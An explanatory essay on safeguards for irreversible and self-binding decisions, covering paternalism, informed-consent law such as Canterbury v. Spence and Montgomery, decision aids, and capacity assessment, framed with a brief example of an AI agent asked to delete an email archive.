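# Safeguards for irreversible and self-binding decisions, and what they imply for AI assistants

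## Two ways to get an irreversible decision wrong

Most societies have safeguards for decisions that are final or close to it. These rules make people slow down, check something or involve somebody else before they act. Surgeons must explain an operation before they perform it. Some sellers must give customers a few days to withdraw from a contract. In a few countries, psychiatric patients can sign a document while they are well that instructs their doctors to treat them in a later crisis, even if they refuse at the time. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over when such rules protect people and when they merely get in the way. The argument now extends to AI systems that act on a user's instructions.

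A 27-year-old woman with two children asks her doctor to sterilize her and is sure she wants no more children. The doctor has met other patients who were sure, then came back years later asking for a reversal, which is expensive surgery with no guarantee of a pregnancy.

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a real patient, who is a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder. His manic episodes last for months, during which he is relentlessly energetic and elated, loses his usual inhibitions and does not believe he is ill. He has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one episode, people took his car and everything he owned in his flat, including his bed. When he is well, he asks his doctors to admit him compulsorily as soon as the next episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some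 control", knowing that he will probably resist.

In the last case, a user has a quarrel and, at one in the morning, tells an AI agent to permanently delete an old email account. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as deleting files or spending money, as well as answering questions.) The account holds fifteen years of letters and photographs, and there is no copy.

The woman and the email user are each making an irreversible decision, meaning one whose main effect is impossible to undo, or possible to undo only with great difficulty or poor odds of success. Irreversibility alone is little reason to worry. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the example of learning chess. He could predict that the game would take up his free time and be hard to give up, but nobody would want to make him wait before learning it. He is concerned with irreversible decisions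 that are also far-reaching and potentially dangerous, especially those that damage a person's ability to make reasoned choices afterwards, as taking an addictive drug may.

P's request is a self-binding wish, in which a person asks others to hold them to a present choice even if they later object. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) gives an example in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. A traveler who expects to want the late movie normally makes sure that the hotel room has a television, but another traveler with the same expectation asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

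The standard example is much older. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, then plugs their ears with wax. When the song begins, he demands to be let go, but they keep him tied until the ship is out of danger.

These two kinds of request give a helper reason to favor different selves. With the sterilization and the email account, the worry is about the later person, the woman at thirty-five or the user at breakfast, and the doctor would like to wait and hear from that person. P tells his doctors in advance that his later self will disagree, and asks them to overrule him. A helper therefore can't answer Schelling's question, "how do we decide which side we are on?", by always siding with the later self, which would mean turning P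 down, or always with the earlier one, which would mean deleting the photographs.

John Stuart Mill offered a partial answer, which Dworkin quotes. Mill thought that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but that this presumption weakens when someone tries to decide "irrevocably now" what will be best for them at some distant time, because they are judging an experience they have not yet had. This is a reason to doubt both irreversible decisions and self-binding wishes. It applies less to P than one might expect, because he has been manic and undergone compulsory treatment many times. He says he hates the treatment, but he still asks for it. The woman knows what it is like to raise two children, but she cannot yet know how she will feel about the operation at thirty-five.

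The most common reason for discounting what someone plainly says is that they are in a hot state, a temporary condition such as anger, craving, pain or fear that changes what a person wants. Schelling's list of such conditions includes drowsiness, infatuation, panic, the appetite for drink or nicotine, and the exhilaration that follows success or relief. He observes that friends of a drunk man are supposed to stop him from giving all his money away or joining the foreign legion.

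A person in a hot state may still understand their situation. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab, his leg severed by the whale, begs three sailors not to hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump. Ahab knew what an untreated wound would do to him, and he pleaded clearly. Schelling thinks nobody doubts that the sailors were right to ignore him. If they were, a check on whether Ahab understood his situation would have missed his mistake.

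Two cautions apply to this reasoning. First, Schelling admits that he is not impartial between the person who sets the alarm clock and the person who wants to stay in bed, since he writes only when he is awake. People who draft safeguards are likewise calm when they do it. Second, the earlier wish can be the one made in a state of strong emotion. In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) imagines someone who, in a rage or a short depression after a shock, makes a friend promise something and tells the friend to treat the promise as irrevocable. The person then recovers and wants to take it back, and in that case the later self has the better claim.

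### The two errors

A helper can go wrong in two ways when handling a request of either kind. The helper can wrongly honor a request from someone who lacked the capacity to decide, was under pressure, had false information or would soon have changed their mind. The helper can also wrongly block a settled, informed and freely made request, through a safeguard that prevents it or delays it until it is no longer useful.

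The same errors look different when the wish is self-binding. Honoring P's request means detaining him while he objects, which is a mistake if his family pushed him into making the request, or if he is well on the day and has changed his mind. Blocking the request means respecting his refusal, which looks cautious. This is roughly what has happened to P so far, because his doctors have typically judged him below the threshold for compulsory treatment until the situation has badly deteriorated.

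Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a hundred people ask for something irreversible. Ninety have settled minds, and ten would regret it within weeks. A short conversation stops five of the ten and, by mistake, three of the ninety. A panel hearing followed by a two-month wait stops eight of the ten and twenty of the ninety. The stricter safeguard spares three more people a permanent mistake but obstructs seventeen more whose minds were settled.

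The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is general. Some settled people also show the signs a helper goes by, such as haste, tears, a recent quarrel or an odd-sounding reason, so a helper who becomes suspicious more easily will stop more people of both sorts. Where settled people are the large majority, even a low rate of mistakes among them means many are wrongly stopped. Applying the same test more strictly cannot reduce both errors, but a test that distinguishes the two groups more accurately can. No test will be perfect, and Feinberg, discussing contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery, expects that however strict the tests of voluntariness, "a good many persons will be wrongly permitted".

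How to weigh the two errors against each other is a moral question, and philosophers answer it differently. Dworkin, writing about the proof that legislators should have to produce, adapts a maxim from criminal law, that "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". If the maxim is read as an exchange rate, the seventeen extra obstructions in the example are worse than thirty-four ruined lives. The stricter safeguard prevents only three, so it falls far short of this standard. Feinberg favours more caution, proposing as a rule of thumb that the more irrevocable the harm a person risks, the more voluntary the choice must be before others allow it, because a helper who misjudges an irrevocable act can never correct the mistake.

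They are closer than this makes them sound, since a block is often temporary. The woman can come back in a month, whereas a deleted archive can't be recovered. Dworkin himself thinks it reasonable for people to accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, as a kind of insurance against their own passing fear or depression. He also imagines, as a far-fetched possibility, a board of a psychologist and a second member the applicant picks. The board would have to meet and talk with the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval. Such a safeguard gives people who would have changed their minds time and someone to talk to, while the others have to put up with a delay and an unwelcome conversation.

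But the argument for delay only holds if granting the request would still be useful after the delay. It fails for the woman who becomes pregnant while she waits, and for P, whose possessions may be gone by the time anyone acts. In such cases, a helper who delays is also making an irreversible decision.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people against their will for their own good. Much of the dispute over safeguards depends on a distinction between two versions of it. Soft paternalism permits others to interfere when a choice is not really the person's own, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits them to overrule a choice that is the person's own if it would do that person enough harm.

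Mill's example of the bridge, which Feinberg quotes, shows where soft and hard paternalists disagree. An official sees a man about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds that the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can explain the danger to him. Soft and hard paternalists would both hold him back. If he then understands that the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him go, but the hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to keep holding him back.

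Feinberg defends the soft position and doubts that it should be called paternalism at all. On his account, whether others may interfere with a person's choice depends on "whether or not the choice is truly his", not on whether it is wise. If a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to a dangerous proposal, others may stop the deal overnight. But if he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, they have no soft grounds left for stopping it. Some acts, such as a man raising an ax to chop off his own hand, are so strange that bystanders may presume something is wrong. Feinberg would have someone else look into the facts rather than make the man prove his own sanity. A reason from the man, even a bad one, may help to rebut the presumption if it makes the act more intelligible.

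On this view, later regret does not show that a choice wasn't the person's own. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, considers young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. If the choice is voluntary enough now, a soft paternalist may not forbid it for the sake of the people they will be at sixty. The word "soon" therefore matters a good deal in deciding what counts as a wrongly honored request. A change of mind by breakfast is decent evidence that the instruction to erase the account came from a hot state. If the woman changes her mind after fifteen years, it is more likely that her life or values have changed, and the doctor has no proof that her request was defective when she made it.

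Arneson himself thinks the case against hard paternalism fails. Some interferences protect a great good while restricting a person only slightly, as with a rule that drivers wear seat belts, and he calls it "fanaticism" to refuse all of these on principle. This argument strongly supports seat belt rules, but it supports a doctor who wants to refuse a sterilization outright much less, because that refusal restricts the patient far more. Soft paternalism usually already justifies a brief pause to check what someone wants.

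General rules blur the distinction. A waiting period that applies to everyone has a soft rationale, which is that nobody can tell in advance whose request will last. But it also delays people whose minds are plainly settled, without protecting them from anything.

Self-binding wishes fit the scheme less neatly, because the person has consented to the interference in advance. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Ulysses' plea even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Feinberg would first ask which of the two requests is closer to being voluntary. The comparison is easy when one request comes from a man under a spell or from P at the height of mania, but much harder when the person seems as clear-headed while objecting as they did when they made the original request.

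### The parts of a safeguard

Most safeguards, in medicine and elsewhere, combine a few working parts:

- Information: someone tells the person what the act will do and what the alternatives are, and makes sure that the person has understood.
- A capacity test: someone checks that the person can understand, appreciate, reason about and express this particular choice at this particular time.
- Delay: the person must wait between the request and the act (a waiting period), or may withdraw for a set time after deciding (a cooling-off period).
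- An independent check: a second doctor, a witness or a panel examines the request.
- Binding with a release rule: others hold the person to an earlier choice, under stated conditions for letting the person out of it.

The man at the bridge needs only information. Ahab would have passed many tests of capacity, and a delay might have killed him. A night's sleep is probably enough for the email user, and waiting does very little harm if the account is still there in the morning. P already knows his illness and its treatment better than most patients do. He needs people with the authority to hold him to his request, and a rule for when they should stop.

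## Informed consent: what a person must be told and understand

Before operating, a surgeon needs the patient's informed consent, which is agreement by a person who has the capacity to decide, has heard and understood what matters, and is free from undue pressure. Getting it takes several steps, and the 27-year-old who wants a sterilization would go through all of them.

A woman considering sterilization must first have the capacity to make the decision, which has its own tests. The doctor then discloses what the operation does, how often it fails or causes injury, how poor the chances of reversing it are, which long-acting contraceptives would do nearly the same job, and what is likely to happen if she does nothing. She also has to understand what she is told. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) treats understanding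 as including seeing how the information applies to one's own situation. A woman who can repeat that the operation is permanent, but assumes that hers will be the exception, has only partly understood.

The patient's choice must be voluntary. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, allows a doctor to recommend an option but not to pressure her to accept it. Her husband or other relatives may also pressure her, often where the doctor can't see it. She then authorizes the operation, usually by signing a form. Under common law, a surgeon who operates without authorization may commit battery, even if the operation goes well.

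She can still withdraw her consent, even on the way to the operating room, and the surgeon then has to stop. The right to withdraw is no use to her once the operation is over, so getting the earlier steps right is especially important when a decision is irreversible. P, the man with bipolar disorder, wants to give up this right in advance.

### What a doctor has to disclose

Courts have used two standards to decide what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, so a case depends largely on other doctors' testimony about normal practice. The reasonable-patient standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know before deciding.

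The best-known American case for the second standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old typist at the FBI with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother telephoned to ask if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. She reached Washington after the operation and signed a consent form then. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he lost the use of his legs, which left him still needing crutches nine years later.

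Spence testified that the risk of paralysis from a laminectomy was about one percent. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this, since it might frighten them away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for him without letting the jury decide.

The appeals court ordered a new trial and rejected the professional standard. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that expert witnesses would present their own opinions, or a general habit of silence, as a custom. They also thought that a patient's right to decide means little if doctors alone control what the patient knows. Under their test, doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person would probably give weight to when deciding, if that person were in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position. Doctors need not mention remote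 risks of no consequence, or dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection.

The court was less generous about damages, which a patient can recover only if the undisclosed risk came about and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. The judges did not want a case to depend on an injured and bitter patient's belief, years later, about what they would have done. That worry is fair, but the result is a little odd, because a patient may refuse an operation for any reason but cannot recover damages if they would have refused for an unusual one.

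British courts kept the professional standard for much longer, and formally abandoned it only in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10% of their deliveries the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Doctors can usually free the baby. When the shoulders get stuck, the risk of injury to the nerves of the arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of brain damage or death from a trapped umbilical cord is below 0.1%.

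Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk that his shoulders would get stuck. She usually said little or nothing about this risk because, if she raised it, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'", and she did not think a caesarean was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and delivery took another twelve minutes. He was short of oxygen during that time and has cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented any injury.

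The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery because other doctors had testified that saying nothing was acceptable, and because she had voiced her worry but not asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that a risk is material if it meets either part of a two-part test. The first part is close to the *Canterbury* test. The second covers a risk that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would find significant, even if most people would not. The judges took the second part from an Australian case about a woman, already blind in one eye, whose surgeon had not warned her that an operation might blind the other.

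The Supreme Court added that no percentage can serve as a cutoff, because a risk's importance also depends on its effect on the patient's life and on the alternatives. Patients may decline to hear about risks. Doctors may treat someone who is unconscious and in urgent need, and may withhold a fact if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health.

Spence and McLellan both withheld information because they expected it to change the patient's mind. That expectation is about the best possible evidence that the information was material. Both courts saw that the exception for harmful information would defeat the duty to disclose if it covered such cases, and they ruled that a doctor may not use it to steer a patient away from a choice the doctor thinks unwise.

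### How much patients understand

These rulings govern what doctors tell patients, but patients understand much less than they are told. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers must get consent and often test afterward what participants understood. Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of trial participants. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75% that taking part was voluntary. About 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name even one risk. Only 52% understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. These proportions had not risen over thirty years.

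The figures for surgery look worse. *Informed consent* (Falagas and colleagues, 2009) found adequate overall understanding in only 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. These are counts of studies, not patients. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) makes the sensible guess that patients in routine care are unlikely to understand more than trial participants do, since researchers probably explain things more thoroughly than a busy clinic would.

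The studies probably somewhat understate how well people understand at the moment of decision. Many tested people weeks or months after they consented, and a few tested them years later, when patients may have forgotten things they once understood. All but one of the studies Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed relied on memory; the exception let participants search the consent document for answers. In that study, scores on questions about the study's benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether participants found the right passage.

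Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding, so asking them whether they have understood is a weak check. In an Argentine study from the same review, 51% of rheumatology patients rated their knowledge of the trial they had joined as high, but only 14% showed high knowledge when the researchers tested them.

### Decision aids and repeating back

The most thoroughly studied remedy is the patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or website that explains the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients decide which matter most to them. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants in its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 than people who had usual care, and were nearly twice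 as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the reviewers are less certain of this result, which rests on 21 trials. When doctor and patient went through an aid together, the appointment took a minute and a half longer.

Decision aids made no difference to regret, which is disappointing if safeguards are meant to prevent it. But consent based on false information is defective even if the patient is lucky and has no regrets. Regret also depends on the outcome, and a well-informed patient can still have a bad one.

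The trials also bear on what Spence and McLellan feared. In *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, Cheng, Bansback and colleagues combined 58 trials with 14,981 adults. They found that patients who received decision support were about as likely to choose the more invasive treatment as those who did not (a risk ratio of 0.97, where 1 means no difference). There was no general pattern of informed patients avoiding surgery, but the effect varied with the type of surgery, so McLellan may have been right about her own patients.

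Decision aids do not always work. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial among people with severe arthritis of the hip or knee, 43% of patients whose surgeons used the aid made a well-informed decision that fitted their preferences, compared with 44% of those who had an ordinary consultation. Consultations with the aid took about four minutes longer. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* covers 19 trials among men considering screening, and reports only a possible gain in knowledge and possibly no effect on whether they were screened.

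Having patients repeat the information in their own words, which doctors call teach-back or repeat-back, takes fewer resources. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends that the doctor begin by saying something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel tested. The patient then explains the operation, the doctor corrects any mistakes, and they repeat this until the patient has it right.

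Seely and colleagues describe a randomized trial that Fink and colleagues ran at several hospitals in 2010, with patients having one of four operations, including gallbladder removal and hip replacement. Every patient went through a computer-based consent program. For half of them, the program also prompted the doctor, just before the patient signed, to ask about the essentials and explain again whatever the patient had missed. On a test immediately afterwards, these patients averaged 71.4% and the others 68.2%. The difference is probably real but small, perhaps partly because the comparison group already had a better explanation than most patients get. In another trial, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-question test, received their corrected answers and then went over the gaps in their knowledge with a nurse by telephone. They knew more than patients who had only the routine preparation,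 and still did six months after the operation.

### The signature on the form

Critics of informed consent think that in practice it has become a signature that hospitals collect to use as evidence in court. There is plenty of evidence for this. In Canterbury v. Spence, the patient's mother signed the consent form after the operation. In 2006 The Hospitalist, a trade magazine for hospital doctors, described a review of 70 studies in which patients' consent was legally valid but fell short of "genuinely autonomous decision making". On this view a form can even do harm, because it records that a misinformed patient accepted the risk.

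The usual reply is that doctors carry out the consent procedure badly. The Supreme Court took this view in *Montgomery*, holding that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", let alone by routinely demanding a signature. The judges also addressed the complaint that doctors have no time for such conversations. They said the lack of time was a reason for a legal duty, since a duty obliges even hurried doctors to pause and talk.

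Doctors check patients' understanding less often than they believe. Seely and colleagues cite a study of medical residents who thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time, which rose to 53% after some training. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported that they confirm participants' understanding, mostly by asking if there are any questions. Another researcher analyzed 82 recorded consent discussions and found that nobody had confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. Better forms can also improve understanding. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* includes a British project in which 82% of knee replacement patients understood the operation when they had a form written specifically for it, compared with 58% of those who had the standard form alone.

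The reply is right that most consent is badly done and that doctors could do it better, but it is too optimistic if it means that good practice would produce patients who understand everything. A careful repeat-back added three points in Fink's trial, and the hip and knee trial found no gain. Even when consent is done poorly, patients can still refuse, including those who have forgotten every percentage. Trial participants understand that they don't have to take part and that they can leave better than they understand anything else they are told.

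### Choosing what one has never experienced

Even an excellent explanation may leave out what matters most. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. For example, reading about durian doesn't teach anyone what it tastes like. Having a first child is a much larger example, and it may also change what the parent cares about.

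People ordinarily make big personal decisions by imagining what each option would be like for them and choosing the one they value more. Paul thinks this method doesn't work when they have no way to imagine what an experience would be like, because they then can't put a value on it. If the experience will also change their preferences, it is unclear whether they should go by their current preferences or their future ones. Paul does not conclude that such choices are always irrational. Paul thinks people can rationally choose a new kind of life to discover what it is like, but not because they predict they will enjoy it.

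Richard Pettigrew replies in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that not knowing how much one will value something is just another uncertainty. A person can list the values that the experience might turn out to have, give each a probability based on evidence such as the reports of similar people, and work out the average. Suppose the woman who wants a sterilization scores being glad of it at +10, lasting regret at −50, and staying on contraception at 2. If one in ten women like her regret the operation, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and she should have it. If one in five do, the value falls to −2, and she should not. (All these numbers are invented.)

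Paul objects that this approach has people settle the most personal questions by consulting statistics about strangers. The calculation also doesn't solve one of Paul's problems, because the −50 is the woman's own estimate at 27 and she might score regret quite differently at 35. Still, Pettigrew's method shows why the doctor should tell her how often women like her come back for a reversal, since her decision could depend on that figure.

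The law of consent has never required people to know what an experience will be like. Nadine Montgomery had never given birth, but she testified that if McLellan had told her about the risk to her baby, she would have asked what it meant and then chosen a caesarean.

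## Testing whether a person is able to decide

Nobody doubted that Nadine Montgomery could make her own choice once she had the facts, but doctors do have doubts about some patients. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating below the knee. She refuses the operation because she feels her life has been long enough and would rather die than lose part of her leg. Her doctor of fifteen years thinks she has become more confused over the past year, and she now seems depressed. If she has decision-making capacity, the doctor must accept her refusal even though it will probably kill her; otherwise, someone else will decide whether to amputate.

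### The four abilities

Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, and Thomas Grisso, a psychologist, drew their account of capacity from American court decisions. They look for four abilities. Understanding means grasping the doctor's explanation well enough to put it in one's own words. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. A man with schizophrenia who describes the illness accurately but insists that he doesn't have it understands the information without appreciating it. Reasoning means comparing the options and giving reasons for preferring one. Appelbaum stresses that this ability concerns how patients reach a choice, not which choice they reach, since they have a right to make unreasonable choices. The fourth ability is expressing a choice, in words or otherwise. If an illness makes a patient repeatedly reverse the choice, that may count against them.

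A clear "yes" or "no" is weak evidence that a person has the other abilities needed to decide. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice, but 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the benefits and risks of treatment.

Those scores come from the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), the most widely used structured interview for assessing capacity. It takes about fifteen to twenty minutes, and the interviewer adapts it to the patient's own illness and options. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) describes the order of the questions. The interview with the woman in Appelbaum's case might go as follows (her answers and scores are invented).

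The interviewer explains the gangrene to the patient and asks her to explain it back in her own words. She says that part of her foot is dead and the infection could spread, which earns 2 points. She describes the amputation correctly and earns another 2. She remembers that the amputation could save her life but forgets the risks of surgery, even after a second explanation, so she gets 1 point for that part. Her total for understanding is 5 out of 6.

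The interviewer then asks whether she believes that this is what is wrong with her, and whether the operation might help her. She answers yes to both and scores 4 out of 4 for appreciation. If she had insisted that the foot was healing by itself, she would have lost points here, no matter how well she had repeated the facts.

To test reasoning, the interviewer asks what she would choose and why, then listens for whether she mentions consequences, compares the options, says how each would affect her daily life, and ends with a choice that follows from her reasons. She says she would rather die soon than spend her last years in a nursing home without her leg. She scores 7 out of 8 because she says little about what dying of the infection would be like. Finally, she repeats that she refuses, which scores 2 out of 2.

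The interviewer doesn't add these numbers together, and there is no pass mark. A total could hide a complete failure in one ability, as with a patient who reasons fluently from the belief that the doctors are poisoning him. The assessor has to weigh the scores along with the medical records, an ordinary clinical interview and often what relatives or nurses have noticed.

A low score may also come from a poor explanation. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 56 patients who had consented to treatment but not yet started it. They averaged 3.3 out of 6 for understanding, but 3.5 out of 4 for appreciation. Many were unsure if their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treating only their symptoms. Some may have been unable to take this in, but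 it is just as plausible that nobody had explained it clearly. Appelbaum therefore wants someone to go over the relevant facts again before an assessor draws any conclusion.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs capacity assessments. Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity until the evidence shows otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to, and they may not treat someone as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, describe a similar presumption in clinical practice, but add that there is often evidence against capacity.

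The assessor judges whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to choose where to spend the afternoon but not whether to sell his house, and a woman with a fever may lack capacity on Tuesday but regain it by Thursday. A person lacks capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. This list is close to the American one but does not include appreciation separately, so assessors usually consider a patient's denial of illness under "use or weigh".

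The Act also requires that the person be unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of the mind or brain. NHS England's *Advice on how to undertake the 2-stage test for mental capacity* (2025) calls this link the "causative nexus" and tells assessors to tie it to the specific decision. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a bad decision without an impairment is therefore enough to show that a person lacks capacity. Ordinary anger after a quarrel would be hard to classify as such an impairment or disturbance.

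These rules could soon apply to decisions about assisted dying in England and Wales, because the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill refers directly to the Act. *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026), on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, explains that this reference brings in the duty to support people in deciding, including people with learning disabilities. It is less clear what information they would have to understand. The same website's *Capacity decisions to end ones own life* (2025) notes that *Re Z*, an English case on the subject, did not specify it.

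### How often assessors agree, and what they miss

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors assess the same patients and each judges that 30% lack capacity. By chance, they would agree on 58% of the patients (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.81.

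This is also the median that Okai, Owen and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, found in five studies where assessors used the same structured interview. Assessors without one agreed much less often. The last column of the table shows how often the two imaginary doctors would agree at each kappa.

| How the assessors worked | Kappa | Agreement if each finds that 30% lack capacity |
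|---|---|---|
| Five doctors rated videotapes without a set standard (Appelbaum) | 0.14 | 64% |
| Doctors had specific legal standards to apply (Appelbaum) | 0.46 | 77% |
| A clinician's view against a researcher's structured assessment, six studies (Okai and colleagues) | 0.45 (median) | 77% |
| Assessors used the same structured interview, five studies (Okai and colleagues) | 0.81 (median) | 92% |

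The highest figure probably overstates a little how reliable the interviews are. In most of those studies, the raters judged a recording or transcript of the same interview, which ruled out disagreements caused by asking different questions. But in one study two people interviewed each patient separately, and kappa was still 0.82.

In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (2024), Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues had five specialists, including a psychiatrist, an anesthetist and a geriatrician, hold unscripted conversations with 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. The specialists' ratings of the patients' ability to consent varied greatly. But each specialist acted out a scenario from their own field, so some of the variation may be because the patients faced five different decisions.

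Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, for instance because they share a prejudice. Appelbaum points out that there is no clear standard to check their judgments against. Different instruments also identify different patients as impaired.

With that caution, the evidence suggests that doctors miss most incapacity. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011) pools 43 studies of patients without severe mental illness. About 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people, and clinicians recognized only 42% of those who lacked it. Clinicians were 7.9 times as likely to find incapacity in patients who lacked capacity as in patients who had it. At these rates, among 100 inpatients, doctors would identify about 11 of the 26 who lacked capacity, miss the other 15, and wrongly judge about 4 of the remaining 74 to lack it. *Medical Decision-Making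 Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* found some degree of incapacity in a similar share of patients, 28 of 114.

Incapacity can go unnoticed when a patient agrees to treatment, because nobody has a reason to check for it. Okai and colleagues describe a study in which as many as half of voluntary psychiatric patients had significant impairments. A quick memory test doesn't solve the problem. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a score below 20 out of 30 makes incapacity more likely and one above 24 makes it less likely, but scores from 20 to 24 don't help.

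A psychiatric diagnosis is also a poor guide to whether a person can decide. In the studies Okai and colleagues reviewed, a median of 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment, so most had it. In *The MacCAT-T* (1997), the original test of the interview, many of the 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder did as well as people without mental illness. Capacity appears to be less common in acute mania, where one study found it in 38% of 50 inpatients. P, who doesn't believe he is ill when he is manic, would probably fail on appreciation once he was acutely manic. Early in an episode he might still pass, which is a serious difficulty if his advance request takes effect only when he loses capacity.

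### The sliding scale

Appelbaum thinks the woman with gangrene should have to do relatively well on the four abilities, because her life depends on the decision. He is using a sliding scale, which requires stronger evidence of capacity for riskier choices. The ethicist James Drane proposed a version with three levels in the 1980s. If a treatment is safe and effective, patients need only be aware of their situation and agree to be treated. If the benefits are less certain, they must understand the options. If their choice looks both dangerous and irrational to almost everyone else, they must also appreciate what it means for them and give reasons for it.

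In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the level of ability a person needs to make a decision should vary with the harm that could result. They treat a finding of incapacity as a way to balance letting people run their own lives against protecting them from harm.

Arithmetic explains the appeal of requiring stronger evidence of capacity when a choice could do more harm. Let p be the probability that a patient lacks capacity, H the harm of honoring the choice of a patient who lacks it, and D the wrong of overriding a patient who has it. Overriding does less expected damage when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p being greater than D ÷ (D + H). If H and D are equal, the doctor should override only if incapacity is more likely than not. If H is nine times D, any chance of incapacity above 10% is enough.

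The second result is a reason to worry about the scale, because a doctor who followed it with ten such patients would override nine capable people to protect one. Dworkin's maxim about two men ruining themselves makes D at least twice H, which raises the threshold to at least two-thirds. Under the Mental Capacity Act, assessors avoid this calculation by deciding on the balance of probabilities, whatever the stakes.

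Critics have concentrated on what happens if the woman's performance is middling. She could count as able to accept the amputation but unable to refuse it, because accepting is medically safer and the doctor therefore needs less evidence to act on a "yes" than on a "no". The philosopher Mark Wicclair thought this made little sense, because both answers respond to the same question and depend on the same facts. If she can't understand what will happen without the operation, she can't knowingly agree to it either. The scale could also leave patients free to decide only when they agree with the doctor.

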